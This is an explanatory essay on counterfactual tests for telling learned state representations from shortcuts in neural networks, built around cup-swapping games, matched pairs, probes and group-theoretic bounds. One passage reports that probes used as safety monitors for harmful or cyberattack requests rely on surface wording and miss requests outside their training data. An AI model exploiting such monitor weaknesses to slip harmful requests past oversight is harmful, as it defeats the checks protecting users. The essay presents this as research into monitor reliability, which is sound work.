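# Counterfactual tests for telling learned representations from shortcuts in neural networks

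## What it means for a network to encode a state

A neural network turns an input, such as a text or an image, into an output through many intermediate calculations, whose details it learns from examples during training. Researchers often report that a network "encodes" some fact about the situation its input describes, such as where the pieces stand on a chessboard or which object is in which box. The usual evidence is a readout, which predicts the fact from recordings of the network's internal activity on many inputs. But if certain words tend to occur whenever the fact holds, a readout can succeed by picking up the words instead of the fact. Counterfactual tests distinguish these cases. The researcher changes one thing about an input or the internal activity, keeps the rest the same, and checks whether the readout or the network's answer changes as it should.

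### A ball under one of three cups

The street game with three cups is a simple example. The cups stand in a row, and "cup 1", "cup 2" and "cup 3" mean whichever cup currently stands first, second or third. The ball starts under cup 1. Swapping cups 1 and 2 and then cups 2 and 3 leaves it under cup 3. The same swaps in reverse order leave it under cup 2, because the swap of cups 2 and 3 now comes first and doesn't move the ball.

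Now suppose someone writes down each game and feeds the text to a language model, a network trained to predict how a text continues. The ball's final location is the *latent state*, a fact about the described situation that follows from the input even if the input doesn't state it. The *surface composition* of the text is which tokens (words or pieces of words) it contains and how many of each, ignoring their order and relations. The texts of the two games above have the same surface composition but different latent states.

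Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) used a scaled-up version of this game in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*. They trained language models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects to give the order of the objects after every step. The task is less arbitrary than it looks, because many other tracking problems, such as evaluating logical expressions, reduce to it once there are five objects.

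A language model processes text in layers. At every token, each layer computes a new list of numbers from those the layer below produced. The list for a given input, layer and position is called an *activation*. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as the numbers between the words that go in and the words that come out. Li and colleagues found that the final arrangement was hard to read from the activations of early layers, and that readout accuracy rose roughly exponentially with depth, as one would expect if each layer combined longer stretches of the sequence than the one before.

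Researchers make such readouts with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In the notation of *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), the network *f* produces an activation *f*<sub>l</sub>(*x*) at layer *l* for input *x*, and the probe *g* maps that activation to a guess about the property *z*. For the cups, a linear probe computes three weighted sums of the activation's numbers, one per cup, and picks the cup with the largest sum. Researchers train the probe on some texts and score it on held-out texts.

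### Shortcuts and held-out accuracy

Suppose a researcher collects only texts with a single swap, and the ball always starts under cup 1. Swapping 1 and 2 puts it under cup 2, swapping 1 and 3 puts it under cup 3, and swapping 2 and 3 leaves it where it was. A probe that only detected which numbers the text mentions would predict the right cup every time, including on held-out texts, because the numbers determine the answer there too.

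The numbers mentioned above are a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the right answer on the usual data but isn't the property the researcher means to test. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures of the same kind but could only guess when the shapes moved, because it had learned the locations. Geirhos and colleagues point out that shape, location and the number of white pixels each sorted the original pictures correctly. A test score can't show which rule a network uses if the rules give the same answer on every test item, and collecting more data from the same source only adds items on which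 they agree.

The problem also arises with single neurons. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation dataset in which every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. A neuron that responds to doctors would behave identically on this dataset to one that responds to men.

Longer texts help with the cups, but a shortcut can still do well. With two swaps there are nine possible games, and the ball ends under each cup in three of them, so blind guessing scores one third. Now take a predictor that sees only which words appear, not their order. Three games repeat the same swap, which always returns the ball to cup 1, so the predictor gets these right. The other six form three pairs with the same words but different endings, and it gets one right in each pair. It therefore scores six out of nine without tracking the ball, twice the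 rate of blind guessing, even though the dataset is balanced.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found much the same thing in probes trained to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes were more than 98 per cent accurate on held-out requests, but a simple model based on counts of words and short phrases usually exceeded 95 per cent on the same data. One probe that scored 99.4 per cent on held-out requests recognised none of the harmful requests in a different collection. The word-count model's accuracy does not prove that the probes relied on words, so Wang and colleagues also rewrote harmful requests into harmless ones with the same phrasing ("How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread"). The probes still flagged between 63 and 92 per cent of the rewritten requests as harmful.

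Google DeepMind already uses probes on its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short prompts generalised poorly to long ones. A monitor that has learned a shortcut can pass every test on data like its training data and still miss the dangerous requests it was meant to detect.

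### Four claims behind one word

"The network encodes where the ball is" can mean any of these:

1. A probe can decode the ball's location from the activations.
2. The decoded signal follows the location itself, and not a correlate of it.
3. The network did the work of finding the location, and the probe did not.
4. The network uses the signal to produce its output.

Each can be true while the next is false.

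A probe can decode a state by following something that only correlates with it. The probe trained on single swaps decodes the location perfectly from single-swap texts, but it cannot give different answers for two games that contain the same swaps in different orders. Published results have had the same problem. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) describes how an influential 2021 experiment decoded the states of objects in a story from a model's activations, and how later work traced most of the accuracy to trivial cases. In the cup game, the trivial case is a text whose swaps never touch the ball.

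*Lost with a Map* (2026) reports a more direct test of whether a fixed readout could identify the currently valid value when the same candidates appeared under different update instructions. The fixed readout could not do this reliably, and more flexible readouts never got above 56 per cent. But the models themselves answered only 43 to 58 per cent of the same items correctly, so there may have been little correct state for any readout to find.

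Probes sometimes recover the surface composition of a text easily but barely recover the full state. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave language models texts in which objects move between seven boxes, ending with a question about one box. At the last token, probes could tell which objects the text had mentioned. Probes for whether an object was in the box in question scored about 0.9, where chance was 0.5. Probes for where every mentioned object was scored below 0.3, where chance was about 0.12. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant information once the question arrives, rather than tracking the contents of all the boxes throughout the text. "The state" therefore needs a definition before anyone probes for it, because the result here depended on whether it meant the contents of one box or of all seven.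 A failed probe is also weaker evidence than a successful one. Sion (2026) argues in *Before the Choice* that it shows only that one probe failed on one set of inputs, not that the information is absent from the network.

A probe's readings can follow a state that the network has not computed, because the probe can compute it instead. Suppose an early layer only records the two swaps described in a text, using three numbers to mark which swap came first and three more to mark which came second. The network has not yet computed where the ball is, but a probe with enough capacity can learn a table of nine answers, one for each combination of first and second swap. Its readings will then follow the ball perfectly in either order.

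This is one reason to prefer linear probes, which can only add up weights. A linear probe on that record cannot get all nine games right. Each cup is the answer in three games, and those three games contain every first swap once and every second swap once. The probe's scores for a given cup therefore add up to the same total over each of these sets of three games. To get all nine games right, the probe would need cup 1's total to be higher than cup 2's over the games where cup 1 is the answer and lower over the games where cup 2 is the answer, which is impossible because neither total changes between sets.

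A successful linear probe does not guarantee that a network has learned to encode a state. Alain and Bengio attached linear probes to an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and the random layers alone reduced the probes' error from 8 to 2 per cent. They also stress that a layer can never hold more information about the answer than the input does. The text of a cup game, for example, already determines where the ball is, so a probe powerful enough to play the game could find the ball from the text alone. A network can still put the information in a more usable form. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion, which a person can recognise as a threat more easily from a photograph than from the same picture written as computer code. To estimate how much the probe itself contributes, researchers use control tasks, such as retraining it on random labels.

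A network can compute a state without using it to produce its answer. For example, it might compute the ball's location when the question is "How many swaps were there?", which doesn't depend on the location. Even when a question seems to require the location, the network might reach the answer another way.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small language models to close nested brackets in the right order. On harder versions of the task, a probe's estimate of how many brackets were open correlated at 0.67 with the true number, yet erasing the part of the activation that the probe relied on did not lower accuracy. They then cut single links of attention, the mechanism that carries information from one position in the text to another. Cutting the link from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy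 on distant pairs by 0.967 on a scale of 0 to 1, while cutting a random link lowered it by 0.014. I would not call the erased signal unused, though, because further interventions suggested that it helps to steer the link between a closing bracket and its partner.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe that separates true statements from false ones. They broke its signal into smaller features and removed them in groups. The features most closely aligned with the probe did not necessarily drive the model's behaviour, and inspecting the probe's weights could not identify the ones that did. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends treating a successful probe as a source of hypotheses that interventions must confirm.

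Evidence that a network uses a signal does not guarantee the earlier claims either, because the signal may carry only part of the information about the state. Some models in Li and colleagues' experiments first computed the parity of the total rearrangement, meaning whether it takes an odd or an even number of swaps to produce. Parity depends only on how many odd rearrangements the text contains, so a model can compute it without tracking their order. For three distinct objects, it rules out three of the six possible arrangements. When the researchers overwrote the relevant activations, the models gave answers with the wrong parity, which showed that they were using this signal.

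An activation's effect on the output does not show what role the activation plays in the computation. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) therefore separate causal relevance from causal role in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. If a network is tracking a ball under shuffled cups, and overwriting an activation changes its answer from cup 3 to cup 2, the activation may have held the ball's location, or it may have held the last swap, which later layers used to work out the location.

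*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives a related list from philosophy, with four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent something. The state carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. The first condition is very easy to meet. Yetman notes that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it. A signal for the numbers mentioned in a single-swap text likewise carries information about the ball, but it would fail the robustness condition, since any behaviour built on it breaks down once the order of swaps matters.

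### What "counterfactual" means here

A counterfactual here is an input or activation that the researcher has changed. Reversing the two swaps in a cup text produces a counterfactual input, and the original and reversed texts form a matched pair. Copying part of the activation from the network's run on one text into its run on the other produces a counterfactual activation, and this copying is called an interchange intervention.

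Neither procedure requires the network to work out an alternative, because it processes each text separately and neither text mentions the other. A question such as "Where would the ball be if the second swap had not happened?" does require this. Sion makes the same distinction in a study of whether language models represent the paths they do not choose, noting that an experimenter can compare two worlds in which a path differs without claiming that the model ever made that comparison.

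## How a matched pair is built and scored

By 2018, researchers were using matched pairs to test language systems for bias. The WinoBias and Winogender benchmarks, for example, compare a system's outputs on texts that differ only in a demographic attribute such as gender. Two papers from 2020 proposed making pairs by editing examples in existing datasets. Gardner and colleagues introduced contrast sets, in which people make small edits to test examples, usually to change the correct answer. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton introduced counterfactually augmented data, which adds such edited examples to the training set. Tests of what a network encodes use the same kind of edit and depend equally on what the edit leaves unchanged.

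For the cup game, a researcher could build and score a pair in six steps:

1. Name the target state precisely enough for a program to compute it. Here it is the cup that covers the ball after the last swap.
2. Name the rival explanation as a *comparator*, a simpler predictor that might do well without the state. Here it is a model that counts words.
3. List every channel the comparator could use, meaning any part of the input or the activations that it receives, and keep those channels fixed. Both texts must contain the same words equally often.
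4. Change the state. Reversing the two swaps moves the ball from cup 3 to cup 2.
5. Verify the match with a program that counts the words in both texts and plays out both games.
6. Score the readings on both texts, and compare the result with the best score the comparator could get.

Researchers can control only for comparators they have thought of, so it helps to look for them before measuring anything. In the study of unchosen paths, Sion gave the language model Gemma-4-31B-it texts describing a small network of states joined by rules, with rewards at the ends. The model answered A or B for the first move. Sion wanted to use the activation just before the answer to read out a state on the path the model was about to reject. The original target was the state where that path ended. But in all 300 pilot texts, this state was paired with the smallest reward printed there, so a program that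 only compared numbers would have found it. Sion therefore moved the target to the second state along the path.

The channels are harder to keep fixed in ordinary prose, because almost any edit leaves a trace. *ChainCheck* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that judge whether a set of passages contains all the evidence needed to answer a question. Suppose the question is where a film's director was born. One passage names the director and another gives the director's birthplace. Deleting either passage breaks the chain of evidence, but a classifier that used only surface measurements, such as length and words shared with the question, could tell the complete set from the broken one about 92 per cent of the time. When the researchers instead replaced the linking name (here the director's) in the second passage, the figure fell to 57 per cent, close to guessing.

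A program then tested every pair against nine conditions. For example, the untouched passages had to be byte-for-byte identical, and the edited passages had to share the same words with the question as they had before the edit. The shared-word condition alone rejected 125 of 463 candidate pairs that had passed earlier automatic checks.

### State-changing and state-preserving pairs

A pair that passes all nine conditions can still be solved without following the chain if the new name looks out of place in its passage. Han and colleagues tested for this by having a language model rate how probable each passage was as ordinary text. It rated each passage separately, so the ratings could not depend on the chain. Using these ratings alone, they could identify the complete set in 99.7 per cent of 2,214 pairs from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that need more than one passage. The 11 systems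 they evaluated scored between 73.2 and 99.8 per cent, so even a near-perfect score was not evidence that a system had followed the chain.

To separate the two explanations, the researchers made a third version of each set, with the new name in both passages. This version contains an edit, but its chain is intact. Together with the original it forms a *state-preserving pair*, in which the surface differs while the latent state stays the same. Together with the broken version it forms a *state-changing pair*, in which the latent state differs while the suspected shortcut, the presence of an edit, stays the same. If *s* is a system's score for a set, the two responses are:

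- chain effect = P(*s*<sub>edited, intact</sub> > *s*<sub>edited, broken</sub>) − 0.5
- edit effect = P(*s*<sub>original</sub> > *s*<sub>edited, intact</sub>) − 0.5

A system that follows the chain and ignores the edit would have a chain effect of 0.5 and an edit effect of 0. On a separate set of 2,276 HotpotQA pairs, five of the six trained readouts responded mainly to the edit. The comparison is slightly unfair to these readouts because the intact version has two edited passages and the broken version has only one. When Han and colleagues matched the edits on another set of questions, the chain effect rose for every system.

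A test needs both kinds of pair, because a predictor that answers "cup 1" to every text is perfectly consistent on state-preserving pairs, and one that calls every edited text broken is right on every pair that matches an original with a broken set. *CTE-Bench* (2026) is an example of a test that misses one side. It tests whether models can predict how software would respond after a change to its state, but it includes only scenarios in which the change alters some response. Its documentation therefore limits the claim to those cases and leaves open whether a model can recognise a change with no visible effect. The designers also withheld an early score because a model could raise it by copying old values. They propose counting a value only when it differs from what it would have been without the change.

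*Vis2State* (2026) used both kinds of edit to test programs that answer visual puzzles from a description of the puzzle's state. Separate reference programs confirmed that each state-changing edit changed the answer and each control edit did not. The tested programs had all answered the original puzzles correctly. In one collection of 200 puzzles, they got 196 right after the state-changing edits and all 200 right after the controls. In another, they got 187 right after the state-changing edits and 197 after the controls.

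Answers to a state-preserving pair should be checked for correctness as well as agreement. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) used statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" to describe people standing in a line, then rewrote some of them as "Bob is behind Amy" and shuffled the list. With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1 answered 73.1 per cent of the questions correctly on average, but it got both versions right in only 56.8 per cent of pairs. It got exactly one right in 32.7 per cent and neither in 10.5 per cent, which a consistency score would count as successes. The smaller model Qwen3.5-9B gave matching answers in 75.3 per cent of pairs with eight people, but over all line lengths its answers matched no more often than would be expected from its general tendency to say yes or no.

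State-changing pairs can show when a model repeats information without using it. In *CARAT*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a model descriptions of crystals that contained four lists of neighbouring atoms, each leading to a different answer, and a pointer to the list that mattered. Eleven shortcut rules that ignore the pointer scored at most 27.0 per cent. The researchers then made 882 pairs of questions that differed only in the pointer. Before any training on the task, the model cited the pointer but gave the same answer to both questions in 95.6 per cent of pairs, and it was 25.9 per cent accurate. After training, it gave the same answer in 0.11 per cent of pairs and was 99.9 per cent accurate.

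### Placebo edits

Language models also change their answers after edits that should make no difference. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9 per cent of its answers. It changed nearly as many, 14.1 per cent, when the researchers paraphrased one sentence in each question, so the first figure alone does not show that the model is sensitive to gender.

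The paraphrase serves as a control, so it has to change as much of the text as the edit under test does. When Yang and colleagues had paraphrases alter 60 per cent of words and word pieces instead of 5 per cent, the rate of changed answers to one medical question rose from 6 to 14 per cent. They then repeated an earlier study of patient gender and writing style, using matched paraphrases for comparison. Only 5 of 120 statistical tests showed a larger effect than the paraphrase's, and none of the five involved gender.

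A comparison this strict might miss real effects, so the researchers added a *positive control*, a case in which a working test must detect an effect. They swapped the patient's gender again, but this time asked whether the patient was male. The two models in this part of the study changed 87 and 96 per cent of their answers, far more than after a paraphrase. Adding a year to the patient's age, which should not affect the answer, had almost no effect.

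The language model that wrote the placebo paraphrases may have altered the medical meaning of some of them. That would make the placebo look more disruptive than it should be and hide smaller effects of gender. A null result therefore means only that the effect of gender was no larger than that of a paraphrase, not that gender had no effect.

### The invariant-comparator bound

When a pair holds a comparator's channels exactly fixed, a short proof gives an upper limit on the comparator's score, which Sion calls the invariant-comparator bound. Take two texts, *W* and *W*′, that count equally towards the score. The correct answer is *B* for *W* and *C* for *W*′. Let *z* be everything the comparator *g* receives, and suppose that *z*(*W*) = *z*(*W*′).

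If *g* is deterministic, it gives equal outputs for equal inputs, so *g*(*z*(*W*)) = *g*(*z*(*W*′)). The correct answers differ, so this output can be right for at most one of the two texts. The accuracy of *g* over any collection of such pairs is therefore at most 1/2.

Guessing at random cannot raise the expected accuracy on the pair above 1/2. Let *p*<sub>B</sub> and *p*<sub>C</sub> be the probabilities that *g* outputs *B* and *C* when it receives *z*. These are the same for both texts, as long as the random choice carries no information about which text is which. The expected accuracy is then (*p*<sub>B</sub> + *p*<sub>C</sub>)/2, and the two probabilities add up to at most 1. This limit holds whatever the comparator's size or training.

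The bound covers only predictors that depend solely on the fixed channels. The two texts must differ somewhere to have different answers, and a predictor that sees the difference can beat 1/2 without representing the state. In the pair of cup games above, the last swap is 2 and 3 in one text and 1 and 2 in the other, so the rule "name the higher number in the last swap" gives the correct answers, cup 3 and cup 2, without tracking the ball. In Sion's task, a predictor could work backwards from the rewards to find a state on the rejected path. A score above 1/2 would rule out the named comparator but not these alternatives.

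### Three attempts to read an unchosen path

Sion preregistered the first attempt, fixing the method and the criterion for success before seeing the test data. The two texts in each pair differed on the rejected path but had the same best first move. For each text, the probe had to pick the second state on the rejected path from six candidates, and a pair counted only if the probe got both texts right. It did so in 2.0% of 293 pairs, slightly below the 1/36 (about 2.8%) expected from independent guesses. A comparator that used seven features of the text and the model's choice of A or B scored 19.5%. It received no activations and did not trace paths through the network of states.

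The failure provided little evidence about the language model because the probe itself worked poorly. The probe represented each candidate by the numbers the model assigns to a label before processing any surrounding text. Using these numbers, it could not reliably identify even the first state on the chosen path, even though the text gives that state explicitly.

In a second, exploratory attempt, Sion represented each candidate by the model's activation at a point where it read that label in the text. Accuracy on pairs rose to 0.688. But each text had only two states at the second step, one on each path, so a predictor could identify the state on the chosen path and name the other. This process of elimination scored 0.818, so the probe's success was not evidence that it had found information about the rejected path. More data could not have solved the problem, and Sion cancelled the planned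 confirmation.

The third attempt changed the texts. Each path now forked into two continuations of equal length, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. Within a pair, the two continuations of the rejected path swapped outcomes. The best first move, the candidate labels and the number of times each label appeared stayed the same. In earlier drafts, the label counts had twice revealed the answer. The changed lines came after the points where the model read the two candidate labels. This kind of language model computes each activation only from the text up to that point, so the activations for the candidates had to be identical across the pair. Sion confirmed that they matched bit for bit in 1,000 pairs. By the bound, no predictor given only these activations and the model's choice could score above 0.5.

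The first run of this design gave an accuracy of 0.479, but it failed its positive control. The probe should have identified the first state on the chosen path at least 80 per cent of the time, but did so only 39.9 per cent of the time. Sion therefore treated the run as inconclusive. With more texts, and a layer chosen for its performance on the control rather than on the target, accuracy on the control rose to 0.886. In a second control, the probe identified which continuation of the chosen path led to the reward with an accuracy of 0.756.

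The improved probe could read the chosen path but did not detect the rejected one, for which it scored 0.521 (*p* = 0.18, from 141 families of related texts). The reported interval runs from 0.480 to 0.557, so a small effect remains possible. Sion estimated that a new test with about 600 families would have only a 35 per cent chance of detecting an advantage of 0.02, and did not run it. When the changed lines came before the candidate labels, accuracy was 0.703. In that order the candidates' activations could differ between the two texts, so the bound no longer ruled them out as the source.

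### The chance level for a pair

Sion first planned to count a pair in the repaired test as a success only if the probe got both texts right, with 0.25 as the chance level. That figure assumes two independent guesses between two options (0.5 × 0.5), but the texts in a pair are closely related, so the probe's answers to them may not be independent.

Consider a predictor that always names the candidate in the first of the changed lines. Because the labels in those lines trade places, it gives opposite answers to the two texts. Suppose that this rule points the right way in half of the pairs and the wrong way in the other half. The predictor then gets both texts right half the time, although it has no information about the answer. In 100 pairs, three uninformed predictors would on average score as follows:

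| Predictor | Both right | One right | Both wrong | Accuracy per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer to both texts | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| Independent guesses | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| Opposite answers, right way round half the time | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50% |

If the chance of being right on each text is 1/2, the chance of being right on both is 1/4 plus the covariance between the two successes, which can range from −1/4 to 1/4. The covariance is 1/4 when the model always gives the two texts opposite answers, because it is then either right on both or wrong on both.

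In simulations, a predictor that had no information but gave opposite answers to the two texts in a pair passed the 0.25 criterion every time. Before recording activations for the repaired test, Sion replaced the criterion with accuracy per text, which has a chance level of 0.5 in every row of the table.

The new test also groups variants generated from the same original text into *families*. Variants in a family share labels and structure, so a probe that does well on one will often do well on the others. For each family, the test takes the average accuracy and subtracts 0.5. If the probe has no information, the result is as likely to be positive as negative. The test therefore flips the signs of the family results at random many times, and the *p*-value is the share of repetitions in which the average is at least as high as the real one. In 5,000 simulated datasets without any signal, the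 false positive rate was 2.46 per cent for independent guesses and 2.24 per cent for opposite answers, both below the intended limit of 2.5 per cent.

Ignoring families can make noise look statistically significant. Suppose a study has 200 pairs in 20 families of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 between results in the same family. The standard correction divides the number of pairs by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 36 independent pairs. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026), a paper on scoring probabilistic predictions, gives a real example in which the same differences were statistically significant when the analysis counted 90 related pairs as independent, but not when it grouped them.

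Variants from the same family should also stay on the same side of the train-test split, since a probe trained on one variant can recognise another. Han and colleagues at first took their group labels from a part of each example's name that recorded only the number of reasoning steps. This gave 120 groups instead of 18,534, and related examples could appear in both the training and test sets. After they corrected the labels, their surface classifier's score fell from 0.608 to 0.568.

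### Templates and edits written by language models

When a program generates the texts, as in the cup game, it can also compute the right answer and guarantee that nothing else has changed, but the texts are narrow and repetitive. For ordinary prose, researchers increasingly have a language model write the edits, and must then check whether each edit did what they intended.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used such edits in *UNMASK* to find shortcuts in text classifiers. One task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. In a widely used training set for this task, second sentences with negation words such as "never" are often labeled as contradictions. To test whether a classifier relies on these words, they had GPT-4o remove the negation from examples without changing the correct label. Each original and its rewrite form a state-preserving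 pair, so a classifier that ignores the shortcut should make the same prediction for both. Code checked that the negation was gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether the label still held. If an edit failed, GPT-4o received feedback and tried again.

A human reviewer then audited 100 of the accepted edits and found that 94 preserved the correct label and 98 removed the feature. The label was preserved in 45 of 50 edits on the sentence task and 49 of 50 on a second task, detecting toxic comments. The failures on the sentence task were borderline, such as an edit that softened "never" to "rarely".

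Qwen3-32B did worse on a harder test, agreeing with the human majority on 80.3 per cent of 1,350 examples from a collection built around sentences that people label differently. Ravuru and Srivastava regard this as a worst case, which is reasonable given how the collection was made. But the audit relied on one reviewer, so it does not show how often several people would have disagreed about the accepted edits.

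Even a few label errors can make a classifier appear to rely on a shortcut. The researchers tested ten features on the sentence task and concluded that the classifier BERT relied on nine of them. Removing one of these nine lowered its predicted probability for the associated label by about 7 to 15 percentage points on average. If one edit in ten changed the correct label, a perfect classifier could show a drop of up to 10 points without using a shortcut. On the same edits, three of the nine features moved the predictions of a second classifier, RoBERTa, by less than 3 points, so label errors are an unlikely explanation for BERT's response to those three. The other six features shifted both classifiers' predictions, which could mean either that the classifiers share a shortcut or that the edits changed the correct labels.

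Edits written by a language model can also be better in one direction than the other. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, point out that a small, natural substitution may be enough to give a text one value of a feature, while another value may need a longer or clumsier rewrite. Removing a negation while preserving the meaning usually takes more than deleting a word, so length and phrasing change too. Ravuru and Srivastava accept that their edits cannot hold everything else fixed and treat the measured shift as an upper limit on what the feature itself contributes. A placebo paraphrase of the same size would show how much of that shift comes from rewording alone.

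## Same inputs in a different order

The most direct control for surface composition is to keep every word and change only the order. The two cup games from the start, which make their swaps in opposite orders, form such a pair. By the bound Sion states, a predictor that only counts words gets at most half of such texts right. But some facts about the final state are the same in any order, so these pairs cannot test whether a network tracks them. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, identified exactly which facts these are and found that many networks learn only those.

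### Six arrangements of three cups

Suppose the cups are red, green and blue, and the ball stays under the red one. The cups can stand in six arrangements, written here by their initials from cup 1 to cup 3. The arrangements fall into two classes:

- even: RGB, GBR, BRG
- odd: GRB, RBG, BGR

Every swap moves the cups from one class to the other. Starting from RGB, an even number of swaps ends in the even class and an odd number in the odd class. Reordering the swaps does not change their number, so the final class stays the same. Reordering therefore cannot test whether a network tracks the parity of the arrangement, but it can test whether the network identifies the correct arrangement among the three in the class. The red cup is in a different place in each of the three, so the ball's location is enough to identify the arrangement within the class.

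Instead of a plain word count, a predictor can also count how often each swap occurs in odd-numbered places and how often in even-numbered places. To see why these counts determine the ball's final location, give the swap of cups 1 and 2 the number 0, the swap of 1 and 3 the number 1, and the swap of 2 and 3 the number 2. A swap with number *c* moves the ball from cup *p* to cup *c* − *p*, where we add or subtract 3 until the result is 1, 2 or 3. Two swaps, *c*<sub>1</sub> and then *c*<sub>2</sub>, move it to *c*<sub>2</sub> − *c*<sub>1</sub> + *p*. In longer games, the swap numbers continue to alternate in sign, so only the counts for odd and even places matter. A predictor with these counts gets every game right, at any length, and therefore passes every order-shuffled test.

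If the texts contain only swaps, the counts of each move in odd and even places determine where the ball ends, which leaves nothing to test. Adding a "pause" that moves no cups solves this. "Swap 1 and 2, pause, swap 2 and 3" and "swap 2 and 3, pause, swap 1 and 2" have the same moves in odd places and the same move in the even place, but the ball ends under different cups.

Networks do learn counts like these. Zhang and Li trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to follow a square through quarter-turns and flips. With only these two moves, three counts determine the square's final position, including the number of quarter-turns in even places. The networks were more than 99.9 per cent accurate, and replacing some of their activations changed their answers as one would expect if the networks relied on these counts.

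Zhang and Li then used a task that such counts cannot solve. Each move adds or subtracts 1 from either *x* or *y*. A third number, *z*, increases by the current value of *x* when *y* goes up and decreases by it when *y* goes down. They shuffled the moves in odd places among themselves, did the same for the even places, and kept the pairs of original and shuffled sequences that gave different values of *z*. After 100 moves, three transformers got both sequences right in an average of 96.9 per cent of pairs. The transformers must therefore have used more information about the order than the counts in odd and even places.

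### What a predictor can know without order

Zhang and Li's general result concerns *groups*. A group is a set of moves in which doing any two moves in a row has the same effect as one move in the set, every move can be undone by a move in the set, and doing nothing counts as a move. The six ways to rearrange three cups form a group, as do the eight rotations that leave a regular octagon looking the same. The octagon's rotations are *commutative*, which means their order makes no difference.

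To see how much order matters for two moves, do the first, do the second, undo the first and undo the second. The net effect is a *commutator*. In a commutative group it is always to do nothing. Swaps undo themselves, so for the swap of cups 1 and 2 and the swap of cups 2 and 3 the four steps are:

RGB → GRB → GBR → BGR → BRG

The net effect is to shift every cup one place to the right, with the last cup going to the front.

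Commutators and their combinations form a smaller group of moves inside the full group. For three cups, this smaller group contains the shift to the right, the shift to the left and doing nothing. Any such smaller group splits the states into classes of equal size, called *cosets*. These three moves split the arrangements into the even and odd classes above. Zhang and Li write *f* for the number of states in each class made by commutators, so *f* is 3 for three cups and 1 for the octagon, where every state is in its own class.

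The first theorem covers sequences of three or more moves. A predictor given only the number of times each move occurs can always predict a property of the final state correctly if and only if that property is the same for all states within each commutator class.

The "if" part holds because reordering moves never takes the final state out of its class, so the counts determine the class. For the "only if" part, the sequences *x*, *y*, *z* and *x*, *z*, *y* have the same counts, so the predictor must give the same answer for both, but their final states differ by a commutator. Since *x* can be any move, this applies to every state in the group. The predictor must therefore give the same answer for all states connected by commutators, which make up the whole class.

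With only two moves, there is no free first move, and the counts can show slightly more, such as whether the same swap occurred twice and the second undid the first.

### The best possible score without order

If a predictor knows the class but has no information about which member is right, it will be correct one time in *f*. Counts can give it a small advantage, because some final states may result from more orderings than others. Zhang and Li proved that this advantage disappears as sequences grow. If *C*<sub>t</sub> is the best possible accuracy after *t* moves, then

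0 ≤ *C*<sub>t</sub> − 1/*f* ≤ (1 − 1/*f*) √((*t* + 3) / 2<sup>*t*+1</sup>).

For three cups, the best accuracy is 63.4 per cent after three moves, 38.5 per cent after eight and 33.5 per cent after 17. The formula gives an upper limit of 33.9 per cent at 17 moves, which is fairly close to the best accuracy. The best accuracy never falls all the way to 1/3, because a sequence made up entirely of pauses always reveals the answer.

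One of their proofs shows why the advantage shrinks. They cut a long sequence into blocks and choose a collection of moves that, in different orders, can produce every move in the commutator group. When a block contains this collection, not knowing its order spreads the probability of the final state across the class. Each such block reduces the remaining advantage by at least a fixed proportion, and long random sequences contain many such blocks.

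The formula assumes that each move is an independent random choice from the whole group, with equal probabilities. If the probabilities are unequal but every move can occur, the accuracy still tends to 1/*f*, though possibly at a different rate. If some moves never occur, the accuracy may not tend to 1/*f*. For example, if every move is a pause, a predictor that ignores order is always right. A researcher whose texts describe only swaps should therefore calculate the best count-based score for those texts instead of assuming 1/*f*.

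### Networks that learn only the class

Zhang and Li trained small four-layer transformers on random sequences of 100 moves to output the current state after each move. The networks tracked the exact state over the first few moves. The table shows their accuracy from moves 17 to 100, with one network for each group.

| Group | States | States per class (*f*) | Right class | Exact state | 1/*f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
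| Rotations of an octagon (C<sub>8</sub>) | 8 | 1 | 99.26% | 99.26% | 100% |
| Arrangements of three objects (S<sub>3</sub>) | 6 | 3 | 99.91% | 33.35% | 33.33% |
| Even arrangements of four objects (A<sub>4</sub>) | 12 | 4 | 99.96% | 24.98% | 25% |
| Arrangements of four objects (S<sub>4</sub>) | 24 | 12 | 99.99% | 8.34% | 8.33% |
| Even arrangements of five objects (A<sub>5</sub>) | 60 | 60 | 100% | 1.66% | 1.67% |

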